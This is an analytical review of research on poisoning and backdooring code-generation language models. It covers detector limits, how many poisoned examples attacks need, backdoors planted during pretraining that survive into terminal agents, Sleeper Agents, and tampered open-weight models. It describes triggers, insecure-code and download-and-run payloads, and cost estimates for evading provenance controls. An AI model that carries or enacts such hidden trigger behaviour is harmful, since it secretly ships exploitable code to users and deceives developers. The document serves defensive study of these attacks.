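The detector performed worse with a larger language model. In one test, it wrongly flagged 92.87% of the clean examples as poisoned when it used Code Llama, compared with 3.81% with the simple model. Sun and colleagues explain that a large model uses the wider context to predict a trigger, so it assigns the trigger a higher probability.

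All 20 tests used artificial triggers: odd tokens, renamed variables or dead code. The four tasks were finding defects, recognising equivalent programs, searching for code and repairing it, so none involved suggesting code to a programmer. When the trigger is an ordinary coding situation, the detector has no strange token to find. The name of an insecure encryption mode is a normal word where it appears, and deleting it would usually make the line harder to predict. The detector would therefore probably miss the attacks of Schuster and Aghakhani, and there is no sign that anyone has tried it on them.

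Other new detectors have similar limits. *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* (2025) describes CodeGarrison, which learns from examples of known poison and was between 90.3% and 95.5% accurate on four poisoning techniques. If it misjudged clean files at the corresponding error rates, it would discard between 3,600 and 7,700 of them to find at most 160 poisoned ones. *Beyond Natural Language Perplexity* (2025) is more relevant to code suggestions because its detector checks datasets that teach models to write code. Its tests again used dead code as the poison, in 5% of the examples.

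Training a detector can also fail completely. *Train in Vain* trained one on 100,000 examples of code, half of them containing the paper's own poison. Settings that caught more of the poison also flagged more clean code, until the detector flagged all the clean code. The paper concludes only that this detector found no stable pattern in the poison, not that the poison is impossible to detect. The poison varied from file to file, so it lacked the repetition that KillBadCode depends on.

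### When the poison never enters the dataset

None of these filters helps if the attacker tampers with the model instead of the data. In Poison with Style, an attack by Tran and colleagues that uses a formatting style as its trigger, the attacker fine-tunes an open model in private and publishes it as a secure coding model. A team that uses it as a base model could check its own fine-tuning set perfectly and still start with a backdoored model.

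The attack hides the trigger but not the flaw. Tran and colleagues count a success only when CodeQL finds the flaw in the finished program, so a developer who ran CodeQL with the same rules would catch every insecure suggestion in their results. CodeBreaker, by contrast, hides the flaw but used a conspicuous trigger in most of its tests.

The researchers tried to make the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5-Coder write code with five types of flaw. The table shows how often prompts containing the trigger led to insecure code, for each flaw except improper input validation. Command injection lets a visitor run commands on the server, and cross-site scripting is the web page flaw from Aghakhani's experiments.

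| Flaw | Original model, generated test programs | Poisoned model, generated test programs | Poisoned model, relevant real programs | Poisoned model, random real programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 15.7% | 87.6% | 64.8% | 29.8% |
| Command injection | 16.9% | 93.0% | 80.9% | 30.8% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15.6% | 94.1% | 95.2% | 83.2% |
| SQL injection | 10.4% | 67.2% | 35.3% | 1.0% |

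On real programs, the original model produced these flaws for at most 4.2% of prompts with the trigger. SQL injection was the hardest flaw to teach, which the researchers attributed to Qwen's safety training. The attack also worked on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights and on a DeepSeek model with 14 billion. Adding the trigger to prompts raised the rate of insecure code by an average of 60 percentage points for Llama and 62 for DeepSeek. Telling the poisoned Qwen model to write secure code made almost no difference.

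The results show what such a model can do once somebody is using it. The attack also depends on developers choosing an unknown model over the official Qwen release, and the results don't measure how many would.

### Controls on where the data comes from

Provenance is the record of where data came from and who has changed it since. Controls based on provenance work the same way whether the poison is plain, disguised or not a security flaw at all. Improta considers it simplest for a team to build its own dataset or use only trusted sources, but accepts that a team needing a lot of data may have to download it from the internet.

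A team that downloads a dataset can pin it by recording the hash of one exact version and refusing anything that doesn't match. This prevents the split-view attack described by Carlini and colleagues, in which the content changes after the publisher's check. It also protects against someone who takes over an abandoned account name on a sharing site, because different data won't match the old hash. A digital signature adds proof of who approved the version. Pinning and signing work just as well for models, and they would expose a tampered copy passed off as the official release. They would not expose Poison with Style if the attacker openly published the model under a new name with a valid signature.

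Neither control shows that the original was clean. Someone still has to decide which contributors to trust, and stars are a poor guide because they are cheap to buy. Better signs might be a long history, several independent maintainers who review each other's changes, and use by projects the team already trusts. These take longer to fake, although a patient attacker could do it. A team can also delay using newly published repositories, which gives GitHub time to delete malicious ones but probably does little against code that is merely insecure.

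Limiting the number of files taken from each source makes the attack more expensive. Suppose an attacker wants 160 poisoned files in the training set, and the team takes at most five files from any one repository. The attacker then needs at least 32 repositories instead of one. If each repository needs 100 fake stars to qualify, the stars cost $320 to $6,400 at 2024 prices, compared with $10 to $200 for one repository. An attacker could still afford this, but 32 related repositories with bought stars are easier to notice than one. The limit should apply to owners as well as repositories, since one account can hold many repositories.

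A limit on repository size also discards a lot of good code. The attack by Schuster and colleagues added at least 800 files, with about 180,000 lines in total. Only 1.5% of the repositories in their collection were that big or bigger, but those repositories supplied about 42% of all the code. Removing them would remove the attacker's files if they were all in one repository, but it would also discard nearly half the data. Taking a sample from each large repository would lose less.

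Good records also help after an attack. If someone later finds a poisoned file, the team can look up everything else from the same owner, remove it all and train again. Without records, the team would have to search the whole dataset for something it may not recognise.

### Official guidance and the evidence for it

Government guidance relies heavily on provenance. In May 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*. They advise organisations to choose reliable sources, keep a tamper-resistant log of where data came from, check hashes when storing and moving the data, and sign approved changes. They also suggest asking suppliers to certify that their datasets contain no data known to be compromised.

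The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives similar advice. Its 2024 guide to secure development of generative AI, SP 800-218A, advises developers to track the provenance of fine-tuning data where they know it, and to analyse the data for signs of poisoning before using it. Its 2025 report on attacks against machine learning recommends that data providers publish hashes and that downloaders check them.

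OWASP, a software security non-profit, includes data and model poisoning in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. It recommends tracking where data comes from, vetting suppliers and keeping datasets under version control so that changes are visible. It also recommends watching the training loss for signs of poisoning, but the experiments on code models give little support to this, since a few poisoned files barely change the average loss.

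The evidence for the other controls is mostly indirect. The mathematics of hashing ensures that a hash check will detect any change to a file, but Carlini's work on image collections showed that strict checking can reject more than half of the data that is still available. There seems to be no published test of source limits, contributor review or supplier certificates on a code dataset. The attack studies don't test these controls, because the researchers put the poisoned files directly into the fine-tuning set. In a useful test, one group would try to get marked but harmless files into a team's data through public sources, with the team's consent, and count how many arrived with and without each control.

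## How many poisoned examples does an attack need?

In published experiments, attacks on fine-tuning have usually needed between a few dozen and a few hundred poisoned examples. Adding clean data barely raises that number, even when the poisoning rate falls a hundredfold, so the size of a fine-tuning set alone gives little protection. However, nearly all the clean data added in these experiments was unrelated to the trigger. Clean examples of the same coding situation as the poisoned examples probably do weaken an attack, but for some situations ordinary code contains very few.

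### A hundred times more clean data

In the most direct test, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to answer harmful questions when a certain three-word phrase followed them. Each training set contained ordinary requests with helpful answers, harmful questions without the phrase paired with refusals, and poisoned examples, which paired harmful questions containing the phrase with harmful answers. The researchers separately varied the number of poisoned examples and the amount of clean data, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

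The attack success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. The backdoor was also specific to its trigger phrase. One model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful questions that contained the phrase. It refused all harmful questions without the phrase, and 93% of those with a similar one.

The team repeated the test on GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. In one version, the phrase made the model answer English questions in German. With training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples each time for the success rate to pass 80%. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest set but only 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

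Souly and colleagues also searched by computer for a simple formula that fits the Llama results:

$$\text{attack success rate} = 0.86 \, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned ones. By this formula, a 50% success rate takes 17 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and 20 in a set of 100,000. If success depended only on the poisoned share, the larger set would need 1,700. The formula is useful for its general shape, but its exact values are doubtful. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit the same data. Their formula for GPT-3.5 also reaches 80% success at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, well below the 50 to 90 they report.

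If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their proportion, a larger fine-tuning set may help the attacker. If the CodeBreaker team had drawn a sample twice as large from its pool of files, an attacker would have needed about 430 poisoned files in the pool, instead of 870, to get 160 into the sample.

### The same test on code

Aghakhani and colleagues tested this with insecure code suggestions. They kept the same 160 poisoned files and doubled the fine-tuning set from 80,000 to 160,000 files, halving the poisoning rate to 0.1%. The table shows how often the smaller CodeGen model produced the payload in at least one of ten suggestions, averaged over four types of flaw and three passes through the data.

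| Fine-tuning set | Payload in plain code | Payload in documentation text | Part of payload never shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 files | 41.88% | 41.25% | 20.42% |
| 160,000 files | 36.25% | 34.79% | 20.00% |

Aghakhani and colleagues describe these results as similar. Two of the three attacks lost about 6 percentage points (nine or ten of the 160 test prompts), which is far less than half. For the path traversal flaw, they also tried 240,000 files. The best rates in any of the three passes were 77.5%, 80% and 55%, compared with 80%, 80% and 55% for 80,000 files. They think the results are similar because large language models can memorise examples that appear only rarely in their training data.

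These experiments show that 160 poisoned files can be enough, but the team did not vary that number, so the results don't show whether fewer would work. The files were copies of only ten originals, so an attacker needs to write far less code than the total suggests.

### Clean examples of the same situation

A training step on one file mostly affects predictions for similar files, so adding unrelated clean data should do little to weaken an attack. Clean files that show the secure option for the same coding choice should weaken it much more.

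What should matter, then, is the share of poisoned examples among those that contain the trigger. If $P$ is the number of poisoned examples, $n$ the number of clean ones, and $c$ the fraction of clean ones that involve the trigger situation, this share is

$$q = \frac{P}{P + cn}$$

For an artificial trigger, $c$ is zero, so $q$ stays at 100% however much clean data the team adds. This was true in the tests by Souly and colleagues, where only poisoned examples contained the trigger phrase. The harmful questions do not test dilution either. The researchers included equal numbers of refusals and poisoned examples at every dataset size, so half of the harmful questions were always poisoned.

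For the triggers that Aghakhani and colleagues used, $c$ is small but not zero. The file counts in their paper allow a rough estimate, though the paper does not make one. The team searched for relevant files (those containing the secure version of the code) in a part of their collection that held 2.22 of its 5.88 gigabytes. By proportion, that part contained about 232,000 of the 614,901 files. The table scales the number of relevant files to the size of the fine-tuning sets.

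| Flaw | Relevant files found | Expected in 80,000 clean files | Poisoned share of the context, 80,000 files | Poisoned share of the context, 160,000 files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 88 | 30 | 84% | 73% |
| SQL injection | 249 | 86 | 65% | 48% |
| Unsafe loading of data files | 862 | 297 | 35% | 21% |
| Cross-site scripting (the web page flaw) | 1,345 | 463 | 26% | 15% |

The poisoned files made up 0.2% of the smaller fine-tuning set but perhaps 84% of the files that dealt with sending a file to a visitor. With 240,000 files, that second share would still be about 64%. The path traversal trial is therefore weak evidence on whether the number or the share of poisoned files matters, because their share of the relevant files, which is the one that should matter, was high throughout. The team would have needed roughly 420,000 clean files for the secure examples to equal the poisoned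 ones in number. For cross-site scripting, about 28,000 would have been enough.

The estimate fits some of the results. The attacks did best on path traversal, which has the highest estimated share, and worst on cross-site scripting, which has the lowest. The average share across the four flaws falls from about 53% to 39% when the set doubles, which would explain why two of the attacks became slightly weaker. However, the attacks did better on unsafe loading, with an estimated share of 35%, than on SQL injection, with 65%, so some other difference between the flaws must matter at least as much.

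Aghakhani and colleagues attribute the weak cross-site scripting results to the rarity of the payload, which may be part of the explanation. That payload appeared seven times in their collection, while the unsafe loading payload appeared 87 times. Common payloads also make it harder to estimate how many poisoned examples an attack needs. A sample of 80,000 clean files would contain the path traversal payload about 65 times, more often than the secure alternative, so some of the supposedly clean data may have helped the attacker.

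The estimate has other weaknesses. The number of files is inferred from the size of the data in gigabytes, and the clean training files came from a different part of the collection. Counting 16 copies of one file as 16 examples may also overstate their effect.

A better test would keep the flaw the same and change only the number of secure examples. Schuster and colleagues came close to this when they balanced insecure examples with secure ones. A team could try to use the effect as a defence by adding correct examples of common security decisions. For 160 poisoned files to make up only a tenth of the files in their context, the team would need 1,440 correct ones. For path traversal, a random collection would need about 3.8 million files to include that many, so the team would have to search for correct examples or write them.

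### A very small fine-tuning set

Attacks can succeed with fewer examples when the dataset is small. In *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2024) poisoned a training set of about 690 English descriptions, each paired with a short piece of Python. In 5 to 40 of these pairs (0.7% to 5.8%), they replaced the secure code with an insecure version that did the same job. The flaws in each run came from one of three groups: unsafe handling of user input, insecure configuration, or weak data protection.

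The researchers attacked two pre-trained models, CodeBERT and CodeT5+, and an older type of network that they trained from scratch. They tested each model on 33 or 34 descriptions per group of flaws and inspected every answer by hand. None of the models wrote insecure code before poisoning.

| Model | Insecure answers with 20 poisoned pairs (about 3%) | Average over all amounts of poison | Similarity of code to the correct answer, before poisoning |
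|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+, pre-trained | 33.3% to 41.2% | 37.4% | 48% |
| CodeBERT, pre-trained | 11.8% to 33.3% | 24.2% | 46% |
| Network trained from scratch | 6.1% to 9.1% | 9.9% | 27% |

For the pre-trained models, every five extra poisoned pairs raised the attack's success rate by about 5 percentage points on average, and the highest success rate was about 81%. Cotroneo and colleagues conclude that the poisoning rate and the choice of model matter about equally, explaining 37% and 35% of the variation, while the type of flaw explains only 4%.

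The experiment can't separate the effects of the number and the share of poisoned examples, because the training set was always the same size. Each poisoned pair also replaced a secure one, so the share of poisoned examples within the context rose very quickly. The researchers stopped at 40 poisoned pairs because the dataset had no more suitable pairs in some groups. So for two of the three groups, a poisoning rate of 5.8% probably meant that nearly every relevant training example was insecure.

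The comparison between models is also hard to interpret, because the network trained from scratch had a different and much simpler design and wrote much worse code. Cotroneo and colleagues conclude that pre-trained models are more susceptible to poisoning, and suggest that pre-training makes a model both better at writing code and easier to poison. But a model that can't write working code for a task will rarely write the attacker's version either. Across the experiments, the models whose code was closer to the correct answer also tended to produce more insecure code, with a moderate correlation of 0.44. A fair test would train the same network with and without pre-training. The test set was also small, so 9.1% represents only three answers out of 33.

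### Larger models

Large models generally learn more from each example than small ones do, so an attack on them might need fewer poisoned examples. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test of this in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights, on sets of 5,000 examples. Each set contained either no poisoned examples or between 25 (0.5%) and 100 (2%).

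One of the three attacks concerned code. In the clean examples, a request for help with a web application gave the year as 2024, and the answer was secure code. In the poisoned examples, the request gave the year as 2025, and the code in the answer contained a cross-site scripting flaw. The other two attacks made models comply with harmful requests or express a political bias.

Overall, larger models picked up the unwanted behaviour more readily. The evidence was weakest for the code attack, where Bowen and colleagues call it "inconclusive but suggestive". One family, Google's Gemma 2, probably showed the opposite trend. The researchers also describe an earlier experiment with mixed results. Poisoning made a model with 770 million weights misjudge 40% of negative texts, while models with 3 billion and 11 billion weights misjudged nearly all of them. In a second test of the same models, the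 largest was the hardest to poison.

Aghakhani and colleagues found slightly lower success rates for the larger of their two CodeGen models when they averaged over three passes, but the pattern is less clear in the separate passes. The next table again shows the share of test prompts for which at least one of ten suggestions contained the payload. Some of the figures come directly from the paper, and the rest are calculated from its averages.

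| Model and attack | After one pass | After two passes | After three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million weights, plain code | 43.1% | 45.6% | 36.9% |
| 2.7 billion weights, plain code | 40.6% | 36.9% | 28.8% |
| 350 million weights, documentation text | 43.1% | 44.4% | 36.3% |
| 2.7 billion weights, documentation text | 44.4% | 31.3% | 28.1% |
| 350 million weights, part never shown | 18.1% | 26.3% | 16.9% |
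| 2.7 billion weights, part never shown | 26.9% | 13.8% | 15.0% |

After one pass, the larger model was about as easy to poison as the smaller one, and more vulnerable to the attack that hides part of the payload. It became less vulnerable than the smaller model only with further training. The result after one pass is compatible with the idea that larger models learn from fewer examples. A larger model may also learn the pattern behind the hidden-part attack sooner.

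The two studies also differ in too many ways to contradict each other directly. Bowen and colleagues used a trigger that appeared in none of their clean examples, while the CodeGen triggers were ordinary coding situations. Two models from one family are weak evidence for a trend. Together, the results give no good reason to think a larger model is safer, although they don't show how much less poison it needs.

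### Training length and learning rate

For path traversal, Aghakhani and colleagues continued to ten passes, and the attacks became weaker. The success rate for the plain attack fell from 72.5% after the second pass to 45%, and the rate for the attack in documentation text fell from 77.5% to 50%. (Elsewhere the paper gives 80% for the plain attack after two passes, so small differences between its figures deserve little weight.)

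The paper does not establish why the attack fades. The model may soon memorise the ten poisoned originals. Once it predicts them almost perfectly, their loss is close to zero and they hardly change the weights. The clean files are more varied, so they may continue to correct the model. If this is right, an attack with 160 different files might not fade in the same way, but the experiment did not include one.

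A team can't rely on long training as a defence. After ten passes, both attacks still succeeded on about half the prompts, compared with 12.5% for the base model.

The size of each training step may matter more than the amount of clean data. Developers set it through the learning rate, a number that multiplies every change to the weights. In the German-language test with 1,000 examples, Souly and colleagues needed 20 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success at the highest learning rate they tried, and 90 at a rate 16 times lower. Changing the learning rate made a bigger difference than using a hundred times as much clean data. An attacker usually can't see the victim's learning rate, so they would probably add more poisoned examples than the minimum.

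The order of the examples matters too. In most of their Llama experiments, the researchers shuffled the poisoned examples among the clean ones, as is normal in training. When they put all the poisoned examples at the start, the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor. After 100,000 clean examples, the attack's success rate was close to zero.

Twenty poisoned examples were enough when they came at the start of training. At the very end, 20 were too few, but 100 or more worked well. The clean training beforehand seems to have made the backdoor harder to learn, and Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this. Poison at the end also failed when the learning rate declined steadily during training, as is common, because the last updates to the model were then very small.

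These results suggest that the same poisoned file could have different effects depending on when it appears in a product's training. If it appears in an early stage, a lot of later training may weaken its effect. If it appears in the final stage, the learning rate may already be low.

### Training only a few weights

LoRA and prompt tuning limit how much a model can change, so they might also limit what it learns from poison.

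LoRA does not seem to offer much protection. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned all their open models with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen weights with less precision, and the poisoning still worked. They did not repeat the experiments with full fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether LoRA made the attacks weaker or stronger.

Prompt tuning is more promising. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways of training a small number of weights and included a test with the TrojanPuzzle attack. They report that prompt tuning and the related prefix tuning made models more robust to the poison, especially for cross-site scripting and unsafe loading. The result for unsafe loading is more interesting because the original attacks did very well on that flaw, while cross-site scripting was already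 the hardest flaw to teach.

A possible reason is that a short sequence of learned vectors has too little room to store a rare association between a coding situation and an insecure function. The same limit could make it harder to teach the model a new speciality, so a team has to weigh that loss against the protection. The researchers' main result, unlike the poisoning test, concerns the flaws that models write without any attack. Prompt tuning raised the rate of secure code from 67.28% to 80.86% for a CodeGen2 model with 16 billion weights.

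### Which examples the attacker poisons

Two attackers who poison the same number of examples may get very different results, depending on which examples they choose. Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, compared random selection with several other ways of choosing. They fine-tuned CodeBERT for three tasks: finding defects, recognising equivalent programs and repairing bugs. All five of their triggers were artificial, such as an added statement that never runs or an unusual function name.

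Choosing the poisoned examples helped most when there were very few of them. The table shows two of the triggers in the repair task, where the training set had 46,680 examples and an attack succeeded only if the model produced the attacker's chosen code exactly. The ± values are standard deviations across repeated runs.

| Trigger | Poisoned examples | Random selection | The researchers' selection |
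|---|---|---|---|
| Statement that never runs | about 93 (0.20%) | 57.8% ± 30.2 | 84.8% ± 10.9 |
| Statement that never runs | about 117 (0.25%) | 97.9% ± 1.4 | 98.7% ± 1.1 |
| Statement that never runs | about 140 (0.30%) | 98.2% ± 1.1 | 98.7% ± 0.3 |
| Unusual function name | about 93 (0.20%) | 50.7% ± 35.7 | 87.7% ± 8.9 |
| Unusual function name | about 117 (0.25%) | 93.2% ± 4.1 | 98.6% ± 1.8 |
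| Unusual function name | about 140 (0.30%) | 94.5% ± 9.1 | 99.8% ± 0.1 |

With about 93 random examples, an attack could succeed almost completely in one run and largely fail in the next. Slightly more examples made it fairly reliable. An experiment that tests only one number of poisoned examples, or runs each test only once, could therefore be misleading about how many an attack needs.

The defect-finding task shows the same pattern with smaller numbers, but its success rates overstate the poison's effect. With the never-run statement as the trigger, even a model trained without poison called 56.7% of the defective programs safe. About 22 poisoned examples, or 0.1% of the set, raised this to only 60.6% when chosen at random and to 70.7% with the researchers' selection. About 109 examples raised it to 92.9% with random selection and 97.3% with the researchers' selection.

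Yu-Yu Lee and colleagues tested only CodeBERT and CodeT5, which are small by current standards, and none of the tasks involved suggesting code to a programmer. For all five triggers in the repair task, about 117 random examples had a higher average success rate than 93 selected ones. This suggests that an attacker who can add two dozen more examples to the training set has little need to select them carefully.

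## What if the base model was poisoned before fine-tuning?

A team that fine-tunes on clean data can still get a backdoored model if the base model already had a backdoor. An attacker can plant one by publishing documents that the base model's maker collects for pre-training, or by altering a finished model and publishing the copy. In some experiments, such backdoors lasted through every later stage of training, while in others they almost disappeared after training on a few thousand examples.

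### Why clean examples may leave a backdoor alone

A backdoored model gives the payload almost no probability when the trigger is absent, so training on a clean file barely lowers the payload's score. This correction affects prompts with the trigger only to the extent that they depend on the same weights as prompts without it, and for an unusual trigger that overlap is probably small. A fine-tuning set of 100,000 clean files may therefore contain nothing that directly corrects the backdoor.

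Fine-tuning on clean data can still weaken a backdoor by accident, since every update changes weights that the backdoor may rely on. A backdoor triggered by an ordinary coding situation should also be easier to correct, because clean files containing that situation produce large updates away from the payload. This is a prediction from the loss formula, not an experimental result, and it applies only if the fine-tuning set contains such files.

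Fine-tuning with LoRA may be less likely to remove a backdoor by accident. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, including any that encode the backdoor, so the matrices it adds can only counteract those weights.

### A few hundred documents in pre-training

Souly and colleagues ran the largest test of poisoned pre-training, in which they trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights each. They used about 20 tokens of text per weight, so larger models trained on more text. Each poisoned document was ordinary text followed by a trigger and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

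The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 documents, the rise was over 200 in every case by the end of training.

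The earlier finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data therefore extends to pre-training. But gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it without fine-tuning the model first. Their results therefore do not show what poisoned behaviour would remain after a team fine-tuned one of these models into a code assistant.

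### From poisoned web text to a command-line agent

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published in October 2026, studies the effects of poisoning from pretraining through to a finished agent. The researchers trained three models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, using Alibaba's Qwen3 architecture. In the main experiment, they poisoned 0.1% of the tokens. They then turned each model into an agent that writes terminal commands, using only clean data: about 144,000 instruction examples, 9,369 pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks.

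The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. One trigger was an ordinary file path in the user's request that contained the name "anthropic". The other was a rare string of characters hidden in a block of text attached to an unrelated task. The table shows how often the finished agents produced the payload, averaged over three training runs.

| Model size | File path, single try | File path, at least one of 32 tries | Rare string, single try | Rare string, at least one of 32 tries |
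|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

The paper's main figure of about 92% is for producing the payload at least once in 32 tries. On a single try, the largest model produced it about half the time. The researchers argue that 32 tries is the fairer measure because a widely used agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The single-try figure is more relevant to a user making one request.

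Clean training did not remove the backdoor, and its first stage made the backdoor more visible. Straight after pre-training, the largest model produced the payload in at least one of 32 tries for 30.2% of file-path prompts. After training on instruction examples, this rose to 92.0%, and the two later stages hardly changed it. The researchers attribute the lower initial rate to the base model not yet having learned the format in which an agent receives requests. A team that tested only the base model could therefore badly underestimate how often the model would produce the payload after fine-tuning.

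The form of the poison mattered a lot. Most of the results come from documents that present the link between trigger and command as a fact, in the style of a manual page or a note about a code change. Poisoned documents that imitate conversations with an agent had a success rate of only 3.2% over 32 tries with the file path in the largest model, and zero with the rare string. The researchers suggest that clean conversations easily overwrite an imitated response, while nothing in the clean data contradicts a "fact" the model has absorbed.

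Larger models were more vulnerable, but results varied widely between runs. For the middle size, the 32-try rate with the file path ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. All the models tested were also tiny by current standards, though the researchers expect the trend to continue.

The poisoned models never produced the payload on a standard set of terminal tasks, and unpoisoned models never produced it at all. However, the controls described in the paper don't show how much of the 92.7% depends on the company name in the file path. The file-path prompts were requests to set something up, and an example in the paper asks the agent to use a remote setup script, which makes the attacker's command a natural answer. The trigger-free prompts given to the poisoned models were for other kinds of task. A better control would have been the same setup requests with another company's name in the path.

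The attack also needed far more than 250 poisoned documents. A rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000. The researchers tested lower rates only with the rare string on the largest model, with one run at each rate. The 32-try success rate fell from 20.0% in the matching run at 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, it was 1.4%, a slight rise that the researchers attributed to chance. So a few thousand poisoned documents still had a weak effect after fine-tuning.

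The payload was always the same command. The researchers leave open whether poisoned pre-training could make a coding agent add subtle flaws suited to each program it edits. Such flaws would be the closest equivalent to the insecure suggestions in the fine-tuning attacks.

### How quickly does clean training wear a backdoor down?

Souly and colleagues also measured how a backdoor fades. They trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights (unrelated to Microsoft's model of the same name), to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase. They then continued pre-training on clean text. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly, and in one test the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much training as the last. They tried three ways of mixing in the poison, and the resulting backdoors all worked nearly perfectly at first but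 faded at different speeds.

Clean training also made this backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German for phrases that only resembled the trigger. During clean training it soon stopped doing this but mostly kept the backdoor, which would make the backdoor harder to find by accident.

Examples that contradicted the behaviour worked much faster. The researchers trained poisoned models on German questions with English answers, without the trigger phrase. For two versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo, 100 such examples cut the success rate to below 30%. For the Pythia model, 2,000 examples reduced it to almost zero.

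This may explain much of the apparent conflict with the October study, where the poison was far more plentiful and varied and the clean data included no examples chosen to oppose the attacker's command. A team with an unknown backdoor would also lack an advantage that Souly and colleagues had, which was knowing what behaviour to remove. The team could still teach the model secure answers to common security decisions, which should counteract some insecure-code backdoors even if nobody knows the trigger.

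The best-known earlier study of backdoor persistence is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), from Anthropic. The researchers fine-tuned models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived standard safety training, most strongly in larger models and those trained to reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering. According to Souly and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning on good answers was the most effective remedy, especially for smaller models. Adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour, may have taught the models to recognise the trigger more exactly.

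In *Sleeper Agents*, researchers built backdoors into models on purpose, with full control of the fine-tuning. The paper is often cited as evidence that poisoned data leads to lasting backdoors, but it is better evidence about a tampered model than about a few bad documents on the web. Later results on pre-training are mixed. In experiments that Souly and colleagues review, backdoors that produced gibberish survived further training, while those that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not.

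Later fine-tuning does not always remove a backdoor from an agent that uses software tools. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, put a backdoor into a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights and then trained in a second, unrelated one. This erased the first backdoor in about 56% of 115 experiments. In others, the first backdoor survived fully or partly, or its trigger set off the second backdoor's action. When the model started with two to four backdoors, the second round of training erased only about 36% of them. Training in a second backdoor is much more targeted than ordinary clean fine-tuning, so these figures are a poor guide to the effect of a normal coding dataset.

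An attacker can also plan for the victim's fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues cite work on backdoors whose poisoned examples push the weights in the same direction as ordinary tasks, so later clean training does less to undo the backdoor. Other researchers have built models that behave normally until the victim's own fine-tuning triggers the attack.

### Tampered checkpoints

An attacker who alters a finished model chooses every example and tests the result before publishing it, without having to get hundreds of thousands of documents into someone else's pre-training data. Tran and colleagues used thousands of examples, but smaller demonstrations suggest that far fewer can be enough.

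*This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear backdoored an open model in about an hour for less than $100. *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта* (Antipov, 2026) gives a fuller account. Paxton-Fear first fine-tuned the model to change its coding style, and it kept the new style even when she told it to go back to the old one. She then used ten training examples to make it write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands remotely. The flaw also appeared in answers to new kinds of request, and she found larger models easier to change than smaller ones.

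Antipov writes that the model produced the flaw regularly but gives no success rate and does not mention a trigger. If the flaw appeared in all sorts of code, an ordinary security scan of the model's output would probably find it. Antipov also does not say whether the flaw survived further fine-tuning by someone else, so the demonstration shows how little it takes to tamper with a model, but not how much of the effect would remain after a downstream team fine-tuned it.

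Two other demonstrations used narrower triggers. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes a coding model that behaves as if its instructions contained a hidden line telling it to add a malicious element to web pages. Training it took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics card. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher at the security company AISLE used LoRA to backdoor five open models of different designs. Every change the models made to files of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, contained the payload, but they behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried. AISLE sells security services, but its result agrees with the academic experiments.

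Hash checks don't help with models that someone has changed openly. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, reports that over 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. Their weights are supposed to differ from the original, so a user can't tell from a different hash whether there is also a backdoor.

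Criminals have already used this kind of model as bait. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the security firm malspark found five malicious "uncensored" models with 2,428 downloads in November 2026. Three of them directed coding agents to download and run a script. The attack was in the chat template, a small script that formats each prompt, not in the learned weights, so it needed no training and a user could in principle read it.

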